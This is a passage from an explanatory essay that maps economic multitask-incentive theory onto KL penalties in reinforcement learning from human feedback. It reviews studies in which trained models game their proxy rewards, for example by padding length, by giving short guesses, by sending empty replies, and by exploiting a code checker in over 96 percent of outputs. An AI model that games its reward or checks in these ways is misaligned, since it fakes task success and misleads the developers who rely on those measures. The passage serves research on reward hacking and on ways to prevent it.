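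The bound suggests maximizing E[r] − λ√χ², with λ = σ_R·√(1 − ρ²). The penalty weight λ is computed from statistics of the base policy, whereas a developer usually has to find β by trial and error.

We apply the rule to the three-response example, where A is passable, B is good, and C is bad but has the highest score. The correlation under the reference policy is 0.79 and σ_R is 0.47, so λ is about 0.29. The best policy then gives B 98 percent of the time and C 2 percent. The true value rises by 0.57, from 1.29 to 1.86, compared with the bound's guaranteed minimum rise of 0.39. The best KL penalty reaches 1.38.

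But the developer has to know ρ, which is hard to estimate when the danger is rare. If C appears once in a thousand answers and experts rate 100 of them, the sample will miss C about 90 percent of the time. The developer would then find a perfect correlation and set λ to zero, and training would produce only C. Laidlaw and colleagues show that a learned reward with a small average squared error under the base policy must be well correlated with the true reward, but a sample used to estimate that average can miss a rare and very large error in the same way.

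The theorem also doesn't guarantee any improvement. Laidlaw and colleagues construct cases, for any correlation between 0 and 1, where a better policy exists but the bound never rises above zero. In those cases, the rule prevents reward hacking by leaving the base policy unchanged.

### Baker's correlation and Laidlaw's

Baker warned that a performance measure can correlate highly with value and still be a poor basis for pay, because effort may not move the two together. Laidlaw and colleagues use the correlation between the rewards themselves, which looks like the mistake Baker described.

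For answers to a single prompt, the levels of the rewards determine the marginal effects. A policy acts by moving probability from one answer to another, which changes each expected reward in proportion to the difference between the two answers' rewards. In the Gaussian example, the correlation between 4y₁ + 3y₂ and 5y₁ under the reference policy is 0.8, which is also the cosine of the angle in Baker's later measure of distortion.

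The two problems are even more alike if we subtract KL from the true value. For small changes to the policy, KL is about Var(r)/(2β²), so the best 1/β is about Cov(r, v)/Var(r). This is the slope of an ordinary regression of true value on proxy reward. Baker's 1992 formula is also a regression slope, but his line has to pass through the origin. The line for a policy can have an intercept, because adding a constant to every score doesn't change the policy. The best policy achieves a fraction ρ² of the ideal surplus, which corresponds to Baker's cos²θ.

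The approximation is exact in the Gaussian example but can be badly wrong when a rare answer has an extreme score. In the three-response example, it gives 1.2 as the best β. Training with that β results in a true value minus KL of 1.24, which is lower than the 1.29 without training.

Baker's warning applies again when we compare answers across prompts. Laidlaw and colleagues calculate one correlation over everything the base policy encounters, including differences that the policy doesn't control. Suppose each prompt has two equally likely answers. One is a point above the prompt's average on the proxy and a point below its average on true value, and the other is the reverse. Prompts also vary in difficulty, which shifts both rewards together with a standard deviation of 10. The overall correlation is 0.98, although the policy can only raise the proxy by lowering true value.

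A developer who judged the proxy by its correlation alone would think it nearly perfect. The theorem's penalty avoids this error because λ depends on σ_R as well as ρ. Here λ is about 2, but training can gain at most 1 point of proxy reward per unit of √χ², so the rule leaves the base policy unchanged. These comparisons with Baker are inferences from the formulas, since Laidlaw and colleagues don't discuss his work.

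### Where a policy ends up

When a policy takes many actions in a row, small changes in its behaviour can lead to very different situations. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore distinguish a policy's distribution of actions in each situation from its occupancy measure, which is how often the policy reaches each situation and takes each action there, with later steps given less weight. Their theorem uses the χ² divergence between occupancy measures.

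Suppose the base policy has a 1 percent chance at each step of doing something irreversible. Doubling this to 2 percent adds a KL divergence of only 0.004 nats per step, but over 100 steps it raises the chance of the irreversible action from 63 to 87 percent. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that for almost any penalty based on action probabilities alone, there is an environment where a policy improves the penalized objective but lowers the true reward.

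Penalizing actions and penalizing occupancy are equivalent for a language model that answers one prompt at a time. Laidlaw and colleagues expected the two penalties to diverge once developers trained models over several turns of conversation or with tools.

They tested both kinds of penalty in the traffic simulation and four other environments. In the first, a policy sets lockdown rules in a pandemic, and the proxy leaves out the political damage from those rules. In the second, a policy gives insulin to a simulated patient, and the proxy puts too much weight on the price of insulin. In the third, a robot waters tomatoes in a small grid world but can also stand in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes appear watered. The fourth is a language-model test that uses a small reward model as the proxy and a much larger one as the true reward.

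The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, using the best coefficient for each penalty. Higher is better, and rewards are comparable only within a row.

| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | KL on actions | χ² on occupancy | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −10.68 | −2.65 |
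| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not run |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Training without a penalty produced reward hacking in every environment. The usual KL penalty prevented most of the damage but barely improved on the base policy in the pandemic and insulin simulations. In those simulations, most of the improvement came from penalizing occupancy instead of actions. In the insulin simulation, for example, a KL penalty on occupancy reached −48.9, while a χ² penalty on actions reached only −74.8.

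For the language model, χ² was only slightly better than KL at its best setting, but it was much easier to tune. Training beat the base policy with five χ² coefficients, which covered a hundredfold range, but with only two KL coefficients. With the best KL coefficient, one of the five runs ended in reward hacking. GPT-4o mini rated that run's answers above the base policy's only 12 percent of the time, while the worst χ² run won 52 percent of its comparisons.

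The researchers chose each best coefficient by looking at the true reward, which a developer usually can't do. For the language model, the "true" reward was itself a learned model, and they didn't train a policy on it because they had found that a policy could hack it too with enough optimization.

### What the works that link the fields recommend

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest giving a self-driving car only a modest reward for speed, which is closer to the multitask model than a KL penalty is. This would change what the car pursues, because the reward for speed would fall while the reward for cooperation stayed the same. In the Gaussian example, it would be like lowering the 3 that the proxy gives to gaming and keeping the 4 that it gives to useful work, whereas a larger β would lower both.

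Most of Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's other suggestions would also improve the objective instead of making the system pursue it less strongly. In economics, a principal can sometimes get ideal effort by selling the firm to the agent, who then keeps all the returns. Their equivalent for AI is to include wider consequences in the reward. For instance, the reward for a system that tags photographs on a social network might also depend on the network's size, its advertising revenue and any bad publicity.

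Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield draw their main proposal from law. If someone hires a worker to carry boxes across a room and a vase later appears in the way, the worker walks around it, although the contract doesn't mention vases. Courts, customs and the worker's own sense of shame supply the missing term. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes has no such source. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution will have to let AI systems draw on norms outside their reward functions. Under the mapping, this would improve the agent's default behaviour, and good default behaviour is what makes weak incentives workable for people.

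*Consequences of Misaligned AI*, by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, gives conditions under which a principal becomes arbitrarily worse off if an agent indefinitely optimizes a reward that omits some of what the principal values. It recommends designing rewards that account for the whole state of the world or letting the principal revise the reward over time. In a 2022 essay, the machine-learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein compared the excessive pursuit of a social measure to overfitting, where a model fits its training data so closely that it gets worse on new data. He suggested that institutions might borrow remedies from machine learning, such as regularization and early stopping.

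*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) uses an older theory, Holmström's 1982 model of teams. Each member bears the full cost of their own effort but receives only a share of what the team produces, so everyone does too little. The paper varies that share to test whether language-model agents change their effort where the theory predicts. In this model the incentive is too weak, so remedies such as monitoring and penalties strengthen it.

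### Wang and Huang's axioms

The most direct application of the 1991 model to AI training is a preprint by Wang and Huang (2026), *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*. They claim to prove from a few axioms that any optimized AI agent will put too little effort into qualities that its evaluation doesn't cover. The first four axioms are that quality has several dimensions, that an evaluation reports fewer dimensions than quality has, that the agent responds to the evaluation, and that its total effort is limited to a budget B. They intend these axioms to be ones no alignment researcher could deny.

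The axioms aren't enough to prove the result. Wang and Huang place no restriction on how an evaluation combines the dimensions, and they count a single overall score as one dimension. But the principal's objective in their model, a weighted sum of all the qualities, is also a single number. An evaluation that reported exactly this sum would satisfy the axiom and cause no distortion. A real reward model won't match the sum perfectly, but that is because it is inaccurate, not because it produces only one number.

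A further assumption about the agent does the work. The agent maximizes a weighted sum of qualities, and the weight on quality i is:

- λr_i + (1 − λ)w_i if the evaluation covers it
- (1 − λ)w_i if the evaluation doesn't

Here w_i is the principal's weight, r_i is the weight in the evaluation, and λ (unrelated to the penalty of Laidlaw and colleagues) is how far the evaluation, rather than the principal's own objective, drives the agent. Qualities the evaluation leaves out lose weight relative to the others, so an agent with a fixed amount of effort puts less of it into them. This part of the argument is correct, and Wang and Huang acknowledge that it is an instance of Holmström and Milgrom's result.

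Their main addition is a distortion index, D_i, the agent's weight on quality i divided by the principal's. They say that when all qualities are equally easy to produce, the agent puts too much effort into an evaluated quality if D_i is above 1 and too little if it is below 1.

A small example contradicts this. Let three qualities matter equally, with w_i = 1, and let effort e produce quality √e. The evaluation weights the three qualities at 4, 1.2 and 0, and λ = 0.5.

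| Quality | D_i | Ideal share of effort | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2.5 | 33% | 81% |
| Second | 1.1 | 33% | 16% |
| Third | 0.5 | 33% | 3% |

The second quality has an index above 1 but gets less than half its ideal effort, because the first draws effort away from it. With a fixed budget, the index D_i has to exceed a threshold that depends on all the weights, here about 1.6. Ranking qualities by D_i predicts which gets more effort only if the principal values them equally, because a very important quality can have a low index and still receive the most effort.

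Wang and Huang say that developers can compute the index before deployment by differentiating the reward model and asking experts for the principal's weights. Developers would also need λ, which Wang and Huang propose to estimate by comparing an agent's behaviour with and without evaluation. Every quality that the evaluation omits has the same index, 1 − λ, so developers can't use the index to tell which of these qualities is most at risk. The preprint leaves experiments to future work.

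Wang and Huang's fifth axiom concerns agents that use tools. Each tool adds a quality to check, and so do many pairs of tools, so the number of qualities grows roughly with the square of the number of tools. If every pair adds one, 10 tools create 55 qualities and 100 tools create 5,050. A developer who could check five qualities per tool would cover 91 percent of them with 10 tools and 10 percent with 100. This is a plausible reason to expect more reward hacking in agents with many tools. Wang and Huang suggest testing it directly by giving the same model more tools and measuring the qualities that nobody evaluates. But the count gives every pair equal weight, and most pairs may matter very little.

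Wang and Huang recommend evaluating more qualities and making the agent care more about the principal's objective. They analyse neither weak incentives nor KL penalties, and neither fits easily into their model. Its closest equivalent to incentive strength is λ. At λ = 0 the agent follows the principal's weights exactly and still uses its whole effort budget, so it is always best to use no incentive. This matches Holmström and Milgrom's special case of an agent who already wants what the principal wants. A developer with such an agent would have no reason to train on a proxy reward.

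## Where does the comparison break down?

Matching 1/β to incentive strength treats a KL penalty as weak incentive pay. But employers also control work with rules, and a penalty for departing from a reference policy can look more like a rule about how to do the job than like a small bonus.

### Weak pay or a work rule?

In their 1991 paper, Holmström and Milgrom discuss rules that limit employees' personal activities during working hours. They assume that an employer can ban an activity more easily than limit it. For example, an office can enforce a ban on personal telephone calls more easily than a rule limiting them to 2 percent of the day.

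In their model, the agent divides time between the employer's task, which earns a commission of α per hour, and any personal business the employer allows. Total working time depends only on α, so every hour of personal business comes out of the employer's task. The agent does personal business until another hour of it is worth only α. The employer should allow an activity if the hours the agent would spend on it are worth more there than in the employer's task.

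Suppose an hour on the employer's task is worth 1, and t hours of personal business are worth 1.5t − ½t² to the agent. With a commission of 0.2, the agent spends 1.3 hours on personal business. That time is worth about 1.1 to the agent but costs 1.3 in lost work, so the employer should ban personal business. With a commission of 0.8, the agent spends only 0.7 hours on it. That time is worth about 0.8 and costs 0.7, so the employer should allow it.

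Strong performance pay therefore goes with more freedom. When performance is hard to measure, the commission has to be low, and the employer should ban more activities. Holmström and Milgrom call such constraints "substitutes for performance incentives", and use this to explain why a salesperson on commission may do more personal business at work than a bureaucrat on a fixed wage. They also predict stronger performance pay for people who work from home.

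A KL penalty with a fixed β is more like pay than a ban, because a high enough score can outweigh it for any answer the reference policy could give. A KL budget is closer to a ban, because the policy can't exceed it however high the score. *Coherent Soft Imitation Learning* (2023) describes the two as alternative ways to implement the same regularization.

The choice between a fixed KL penalty and a KL budget matters when the policy discovers a new source of reward. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) tried a fixed penalty per token and found that it became "swamped and ignored" once the model found a good enough strategy. When they raised the penalty enough to prevent this, the model never started to learn, so they switched to a budget.

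In theory, a rule is an extreme penalty. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) represents a set of permitted actions as a reward of zero for those actions and minus infinity for all others. A more important difference is that Holmström and Milgrom's employer bans particular activities, whereas a KL budget limits total movement without singling out any activity. The budget resembles the 2 percent rule on telephone calls, except that a developer can enforce it by calculating the divergence.

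Developers can also target one kind of behaviour. *IR³* (2026) splits an estimated reward into a clean part and a part that comes from reward hacking. One of its proposed remedies subtracts the hacking part, and another caps it and raises the penalty whenever the policy exceeds the cap. Like a ban on telephone calls, this approach works only if someone has identified the unwanted activity.

The formulas suggest that the economic advice about when to use bans doesn't carry over to gaming. A ban on personal business is most useful when incentives are weak, but a ban on gaming is most useful when they are strong. A commission draws workers away from personal business because personal business earns no commission. Gaming does earn the reward, so a stronger incentive produces more of it. In the earlier distortion example, the loss from effort wasted on gaming rose from 0.72 to 2.88 when b rose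 from 0.4 to 0.8.

### Giving the unmeasured work to someone else

Job design is another way to protect unmeasured work. Holmström and Milgrom consider an employer who divides many small tasks between two identical employees. They find that only one employee should be responsible for each task, because sharing it would expose both to its risk. One employee should get the tasks that are easiest to measure, and the other the rest. The employee with the easily measured tasks should then have stronger incentives and work harder.

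In the earlier teaching example, the best incentive for basic skills would rise from 0.29 to 0.50 if someone else taught reasoning. Holmström and Milgrom caution that real tasks often can't be separated like this. A factory worker who controls how fast they work usually also controls how carefully they work.

Different prompts are already separate jobs in the formula for the best KL-penalized policy, since the best answers to a mathematics question don't depend on the rewards for poems. But a real model uses the same parameters for both, so training on one can make it worse at the other. A developer could train separate models, one hard on mathematics, where the developer can check the answers, and another only lightly on style.

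*Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation* (2026) has the kind of structure this would need. It trains specialist models, then trains a student model on their outputs (distillation). The comparison with job design is an inference, and the specialists learn from questions with known answers rather than from a proxy reward. Distillation combines the separate jobs in one model, but the student only imitates its teachers and isn't trained on a proxy reward. It would still copy any gaming that a specialist had learned.

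Using separate models doesn't help when the qualities belong to the same answer. If a reward model scores accuracy well and tone badly, the work can't be split between one model responsible for accuracy and another for tone, because each sentence has to be both accurate and polite.

### What an incentive means for a model

A bonus changes what an employee gains from each kind of work, but the employee's preferences exist before the bonus is offered and remain after it ends. Training, by contrast, changes the policy itself, whether or not the model has a preference for the reward. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) argues that a contract is an incentive only if the agent's policy can act on it, and measures how far the policy does so. By that standard, the proxy reward is part of the process that made the chatbot, not an incentive for the finished chatbot.

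However, much of the economic argument requires only that rewards affect behaviour predictably. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026), for example, models the developer as a principal who cares only about the behaviour that training rewards produce, not about the rewards themselves.

*Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) treats the language model as a follower that responds to whatever reward model a leader chooses. It calls 1/β the "reward strength" and describes its model as conceptually related to contract design. This is a partial published precedent for matching 1/β to incentive strength, but the paper does not discuss the multitask model or weak incentives.

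Bergemann and colleagues also allow that an AI system's preferences may be only a shorthand for coherent choices. Wang and Huang take the same view and suggest that a developer could test a model by giving it different token budgets and checking whether its choices are consistent with maximizing some single objective.

Holmström and Milgrom's 1991 results use the agent's preferences only to work out how effort responds to α, by assuming that the agent maximizes αμ(t) − C(t). Anything that maximizes an expression of this form will respond in the same way, whether or not it has desires. A fully trained KL-penalized policy maximizes such an expression, but training may end before a real policy reaches the maximum.

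The results also require the cost function C to stay the same when the reward changes. It does during a single training run, because the reference policy is fixed, but it may change between runs. In the 1991 model, a worker returns to default effort when a bonus ends. In the earlier Gaussian example, training with β = 1.25 led to 3.2 units of useful work and 2.4 units of gaming. If the developer then makes the trained model the new reference policy and removes the proxy reward, the model continues both at the same levels, because they are now its default effort, where the KL divergence is zero.

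The contrast with people is smaller in practice. In the Houston trial, lower-achieving pupils were still behind in mathematics a year after the payments ended. A developer can also go back to a copy of the model saved before the training, which no employer can do with a worker.

In some ways, training on a reward is closer to teaching employees to share the organization's goals, a remedy that Kerr considered in 1975 and doubted. If the training goes wrong, the model may end up with goals that nobody intended. Bergemann and colleagues allow for this by assuming that the designer doesn't know the system's goals. A weak incentive at work lasts as long as the contract, whereas a KL penalty applies only during training. The penalty can limit how much training changes a model, but it doesn't restrain the finished model's pursuit of whatever goals it has.

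### The same distance for better or worse

KL divergence measures how much the probabilities of answers change, regardless of what the answers contain. Suppose a reference policy almost always gives an ordinary answer with a true value of 1. It also gives an excellent answer worth 3 and an answer that games the reward model, worth −5, each 1 percent of the time. The reward model scores the ordinary answer correctly but gives both rare answers a 3.

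| Policy | Ordinary | Excellent | Gaming | KL (nats) | Expected proxy reward | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 | 1.04 | 0.96 |
| More excellent answers | 0.59 | 0.40 | 0.01 | 1.18 | 1.82 | 1.74 |
| More gaming | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0.40 | 1.18 | 1.82 | −1.38 |

A developer who looked only at the proxy reward and the divergence could not tell the last two policies apart. The best KL-penalized policy raises the probability of both rare answers by the same factor. At β = 1, this lowers the expected true value from 0.96 to 0.74.

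A sales commission pays for a dishonest sale as readily as for an honest one, but a worker may still avoid cheating because it feels unpleasant or because they fear getting caught. A KL penalty adds no such deterrent. It discourages answers that game the reward model more than it discourages better answers only if the reference policy gave the gaming answers less often than the better ones.

### When the default is poor

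A strong KL penalty makes sense only if the reference policy is good, just as a fixed wage makes sense only if the worker's default effort is good. Wang, Lin and colleagues give a simple example of a poor reference policy, a base model that gives a politically slanted answer 90 percent of the time and a neutral answer 10 percent. The user values the slanted answer at 1 and the neutral one at 2. If training uses those values as rewards with a KL coefficient of β = 1, the model still gives the slanted answer 77 percent of the time, and the user's average value is 1.23.

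If the reward model instead scores the two answers 0 and 3, the neutral answer's share rises to 69 percent and the average value to 1.69. The developer gets a better result by exaggerating what the user wants. With only two answers, tripling the gap in reward has the same effect as dividing β by three, so this is an argument for stronger incentives.

Wang and colleagues prove a general version for rewards between zero and some maximum. The best reward gives the maximum to every answer above a threshold and zero to every answer below it. The threshold is the average value the user gets from the resulting policy. This strengthens the incentive to give good answers, but it relies on the original scores to identify them. The limit on the reward keeps the policy from moving too far if some of those scores are wrong.

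### When the default is good but easy to leave

A KL penalty may offer little protection even when the reference policy behaves well. Cohen and colleagues consider a reference policy trained to imitate trusted people. The developer wants the new policy to behave much like those people but can measure only how far it departs from the imitation.

Suppose the trusted people never take a certain action, but the imitator can't rule it out and assigns it a probability of one in a thousand. The people's behaviour has a KL divergence from the imitator of only 0.001 nats. A new policy that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the people, because it sometimes takes an action they never take.

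Cohen and colleagues argue that this problem is worst in unfamiliar situations. Their main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator, which assigns weight to every computer program that could have produced the behaviour observed so far, with more weight on shorter programs. For each such program, there is another that behaves identically until some new event happens, then pursues reward. Both fit the past behaviour equally well. If the event is simple to describe, the second program is only slightly longer, so the imitator has to give it meaningful weight.

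A policy can exploit the weight given to programs that switch to pursuing reward in a particular way. If their combined weight is one in a million, a policy that makes the same switch has a total KL divergence of at most 13.8 nats, however long it then continues. More human data does little to help. Simple unprecedented events become rarer as the data grows, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest remaining one grows extremely slowly.

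The theorem shows that a nearly reward-maximizing policy exists close to the imitator. It doesn't show that training would find that policy, and nobody can build the ideal imitator. To conclude that such a policy is dangerous, we must also assume the reward is wrong in a way that makes nearly maximizing it harmful.

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument with Mixtral, an openly available language model. They trained a model to play a teacher in a written conversation, with Mixtral as both the student and the reference policy. The teacher earned more reward when the student's replies sounded more positive. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward.

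With a KL budget of 20 nats for the whole conversation, the teacher learned to send empty replies, and the student did the same. Most of the divergence came in the first few replies. After that, Mixtral itself gave continued silence a high probability, so staying silent used little more of the budget. With 10 nats, the teacher moved towards the same behaviour, but the budget was too small for every reply to be empty. GPT-3.5 judged the untrained model's conversations better in 89 percent of comparisons with the 20-nat version and 85 percent with the 10-nat version.

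In longer conversations with the same total KL budget, empty replies were about as frequent as in shorter ones at 10 nats and more frequent at 20. Behaviour can therefore change a lot even when the average divergence per token is small, and Cohen and colleagues advise developers to monitor the total divergence.

A policy with a KL divergence of 10 nats from the reference can do something that the reference does about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that real teachers stay silent through a conversation that often, but this is a guess about the training data. A silent teacher is also much less serious than a catastrophe. The experiment supports the claim that training can redirect an imitator to a simple pattern with little KL divergence. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't confirm that policies with nearly the highest possible reward tend to be simple.

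The home contractor in the 1991 paper has a similar problem, although Cohen and colleagues do not make this comparison. The contractor behaves well by default, but even a one-cent bonus for punctuality ends this, because the contractor doesn't mind switching tasks. Holmström and Milgrom's solution is to pay no bonus, which for a developer would mean not training on that proxy.

Cohen and colleagues would replace the reference policy instead. Their alternative imitator considers a set of plausible explanations of the trusted people's behaviour and gives each action the lowest probability it has under any of them. If the people would never take an action under one explanation, the imitator gives that action a probability of zero. The probabilities may add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the system asks a person for help.

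If the true explanation is in the set, any policy within a given KL limit of this cautious imitator is also within that limit of the trusted people. But there is no practical way to build such an imitator yet. The system may also sometimes have to stop and wait for help, and staying close to human behaviour could prevent it from doing much better than people.

### Without risk aversion or the right to refuse

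A worker can turn down a job, so the salary has to compensate for its effort and risk. A model in training can't refuse, has no income to protect and needs no compensation. Bergemann and colleagues build this into their theory, where a designer can set rewards of any size at no cost.

The multitask model's case for weak incentives doesn't depend on how much the rewards cost. Rewarding measured work can displace unmeasured work even when the reward is free, as it is in reward-model training.

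The next table shows which economic results still hold if the agent doesn't mind risk, and which still hold if the principal can also ignore the agent's costs and benefits. The entries are inferences from the models and assume no separate harm from strong optimization, except where stated.

| Economic result | Agent indifferent to risk | Principal also ignores the agent's costs |
|---|---|---|
| Weak pay for one noisily measured task | Pay the full value of the work | Make the incentive as strong as possible |
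| Weak pay for a distorted measure | No change | No upper limit, unless gaming does harm |
| Fixed payment for the home contractor | No change | No change |
| Bans on outside activities | Little need, because full-strength pay is best | Ban all of them |
| Separate jobs for measured and unmeasured tasks | Still useful if nobody can measure one of the tasks | Still useful for the same reason |

The result for the home contractor is the most robust, because a bonus for punctuality ruins the job even if the contractor doesn't mind risk and the homeowner ignores the contractor's costs. It still assumes that the contractor puts in good effort by default and follows instructions when indifferent between the options.

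Holmström and Milgrom's proof about job design carries over less well because it compares the risk that different groupings of tasks impose on employees. Without risk aversion, every grouping in their model is equally good. But the argument about displaced effort still applies when one task can't be measured at all. In the teaching example without noise, the best incentive for basic skills is 0.50 if the same teacher is also responsible for reasoning and 1 if someone else is.

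Noise also has a different role in training. In the 1991 model, random errors in the measure matter because the worker dislikes an uncertain income. Training maximizes the policy's average reward, so random errors cancel out if they vary each time the reward model scores the same answer. But a reward model usually makes the same error every time it scores a given answer, so the policy can learn to produce answers whose scores are too high. Errors that look random across answers therefore act as distortion. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) notes that a KL penalty can fail when such errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large ones are too common.

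## How well do KL penalties work in practice, and who still uses them?

A KL penalty strong enough to stop a model from exploiting its reward model can also stop the model from improving. *ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) measured this trade-off for one common exploit, writing longer answers that are no better.

Chen and colleagues trained models under many combinations of settings and compared them at equal answer lengths. Another language model chose between each trained model's answer and one from the model before reinforcement learning. The win score is 50 + 100 × (wins − losses)/comparisons, so 50 means no improvement. A larger β limited the growth in length, but it also kept the policy close to its starting point and lowered the win score. When the researchers also capped the reward model's scores, changing β made little difference.

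Chen and colleagues got better results by changing the reward model. They gave it two outputs, trained one to correlate with response length and the other not to, and discarded the first before reinforcement learning. At the same length, models trained on the remaining output scored higher than models trained on the ordinary reward, even when the ordinary reward had been tuned more. In the economists' terms, which Chen and colleagues don't use, this improves the measure instead of weakening the incentive.

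Sometimes no reasonable β gives much protection. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), whose work Li and colleagues cite, showed that when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can greatly raise its proxy reward while hardly moving from the reference and without gaining any true value.

Suppose the reward model overrates an answer by a million points, and the reference policy gives that answer once in a trillion times. A policy that gives it once in a thousand times gains 1,000 points on average, while diverging from the reference by only 0.02 nats. The penalty would outweigh that gain only if β were above about 50,000. Capping the reward rules out such large errors, and so does using a checker that awards only 0 or 1.

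### Penalties compared with other limits

Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, penalize a change inside the model instead of a change in its answers. Each layer of a language model turns one list of numbers into another. They add up the absolute values of the numbers entering the last layer, subtract the same sum for the numbers leaving it, and call the difference energy loss. Energy loss grew during reinforcement learning and was especially large for answers that GPT-4 identified as reward hacking. Their method reduces the reward in proportion to how far energy loss departs from its value in the starting model.

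The table shows how often this method won and lost against three other versions of Llama3-8B, an open model from Meta, with GPT-4 as the judge. The remaining comparisons were ties.

| Opponent | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | General instructions | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model before reinforcement learning | 72% to 9% | 69% to 11% | 62% to 14% | 81% to 9% |
| Trained without a penalty | 76% to 7% | 78% to 10% | 68% to 12% | 66% to 13% |
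| Trained with a KL penalty | 59% to 11% | 46% to 21% | 51% to 20% | 57% to 18% |

On the first three tests, the method beat the model trained without a penalty by more than it beat the untrained model, which suggests that training without a penalty had made the answers worse. The model trained with a KL penalty did better against the method than either of those models, so the penalty probably prevented that damage and left some improvement over the untrained model. These comparisons are indirect because they rely on how each model did against the method, not against each other.

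Ackermann and colleagues propose gradient regularization, which penalizes how steeply the reward changes as the model's parameters change. This favours broad plateaus of high reward over narrow peaks. They reason that nearly identical answers should rarely differ much in true quality, so a narrow peak in the reward is probably an error. They acknowledge that a plateau can also be wrong, in which case the method could make reward hacking worse.

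They tested it on Qwen 2.5, a family of open models from Alibaba, using the AlpacaFarm instructions. They tuned the strength of each method and used early stopping throughout. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each model won against a fixed set of answers.

| Parameters | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Reference resets | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
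| 0.5 billion | 12.8 | 12.8 | 16.9 | 17.4 | 18.5 |
| 1.5 billion | 20.6 | 21.7 | 27.6 | 27.1 | 29.2 |
| 3 billion | 26.3 | 44.2 | 52.8 | 49.2 | 59.2 |

Training with the KL penalty did between 4 and 9 percentage points better than training without it. Gao and colleagues had found that a penalty acted much like early stopping, but here the runs without a penalty also stopped early, so the penalty must have done something more. GPT-4.1 nano supplied both the training preferences and the final judgments, so the results don't show how people would have judged the answers.

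Ackermann and colleagues also tested reference resets on summaries of Reddit posts, with a larger reward model as the judge. Resets raised the win rate from 62 to 78 percent for a model with 1 billion parameters, and from 54 to 70 percent for one with 0.5 billion. A 1.5-billion-parameter model did about equally well with or without resets. In theory, resetting the reference amounts to lowering β, but none of the smaller values they tried for the 1-billion-parameter model matched the resets. The outcome evidently also depends on how training reaches a policy, which the formula for the best policy leaves out.

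Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, compared a KL penalty with corrections aimed at specific exploits. With the penalty at β = 0.02, the gap between proxy reward and true reward fell from 1.86 to 1.42. Refusals of harmless requests fell from 23.4 to 18.2 percent, but refusals of harmful requests also fell slightly, from 89.8 to 88.2 percent.

Their best targeted correction reduced the reward gap to 0.41 and refusals of harmless requests to 8.2 percent, while raising refusals of harmful requests to 91.2 percent. It requires about 100 to 500 examples of known reward hacking. The comparison includes only one value of β, and another might have worked better.

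### Where the penalty made little difference

The penalty did much worse in an experiment where one language model judged another's answers. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes training Llama-3.1-8B against a judge built from Qwen3-14B, with β set to 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. According to a larger, more reliable judge, the model exploited the training judge to a similar degree at every setting. The paper notes that this agrees with Gao and colleagues' result.

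Li and colleagues added a penalty to their experiments with combined rewards. They trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on math problems and gave equal credit for a correct answer and for an answer under 200 tokens. The next table shows how often the model solved a new problem in one attempt.

| Training | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Before training | 6.8% |
| Correctness only | 31.0% |
| Correctness plus brevity | 11.9% |
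| The same, with β = 0.01 | 13.5% |
| The same, with β = 1 | 7.3% |
| Brevity counts only if the answer is correct | 28.2% |

The weaker penalty did almost nothing to stop the model from giving short guesses, and the stronger one kept it from learning. The two coefficients differ by a factor of 100, though, so one between them might have worked. When Li and colleagues trained the model on each reward separately, the brevity reward moved it 3.47 nats per token from the starting model, while the correctness reward moved it only 0.29.

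Brief guesses scored about 0.5 higher on the combined reward than the untrained model's answers. A KL penalty of 0.2 per nat would subtract about 0.7 from the reward for this shortcut, more than cancelling the gain. Training towards correct answers would raise the reward by about 0.17, and the penalty would subtract only 0.06. This arithmetic is rough and doesn't come from the paper, and the training algorithm also rescales the rewards.

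Li and colleagues use this difference in movement to decide which reward to trust. They first train briefly on each reward alone, then give priority to the one that moves the model least per token. This method chose the correctness reward in every setting they tried, but they warn that a reward can cause little movement and still be wrong.

Measuring the divergence over whole answers could give the opposite ranking. A 300-token solution at 0.29 nats per token is about 87 nats from the starting model, while a nine-token guess at 3.47 nats per token is about 31. Cohen and colleagues recommended watching total divergence, but a limit on it would restrict the honest solution more than the guess in this case.

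A KL penalty also failed on a task where a program checks the answers. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) reports experiments in which models wrote code to solve Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle. The researchers first trained models to imitate human answers, then used reinforcement learning with different KL penalties. With every penalty, more than 96 percent of the outputs exploited the checker. Their method, which adds a second model that tries to distinguish the outputs from human work, reduced this to 1 percent. They note that an exploit can reuse many of the reference policy's words and patterns, so its divergence per token may be low.

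### When a checker accepts wrong answers

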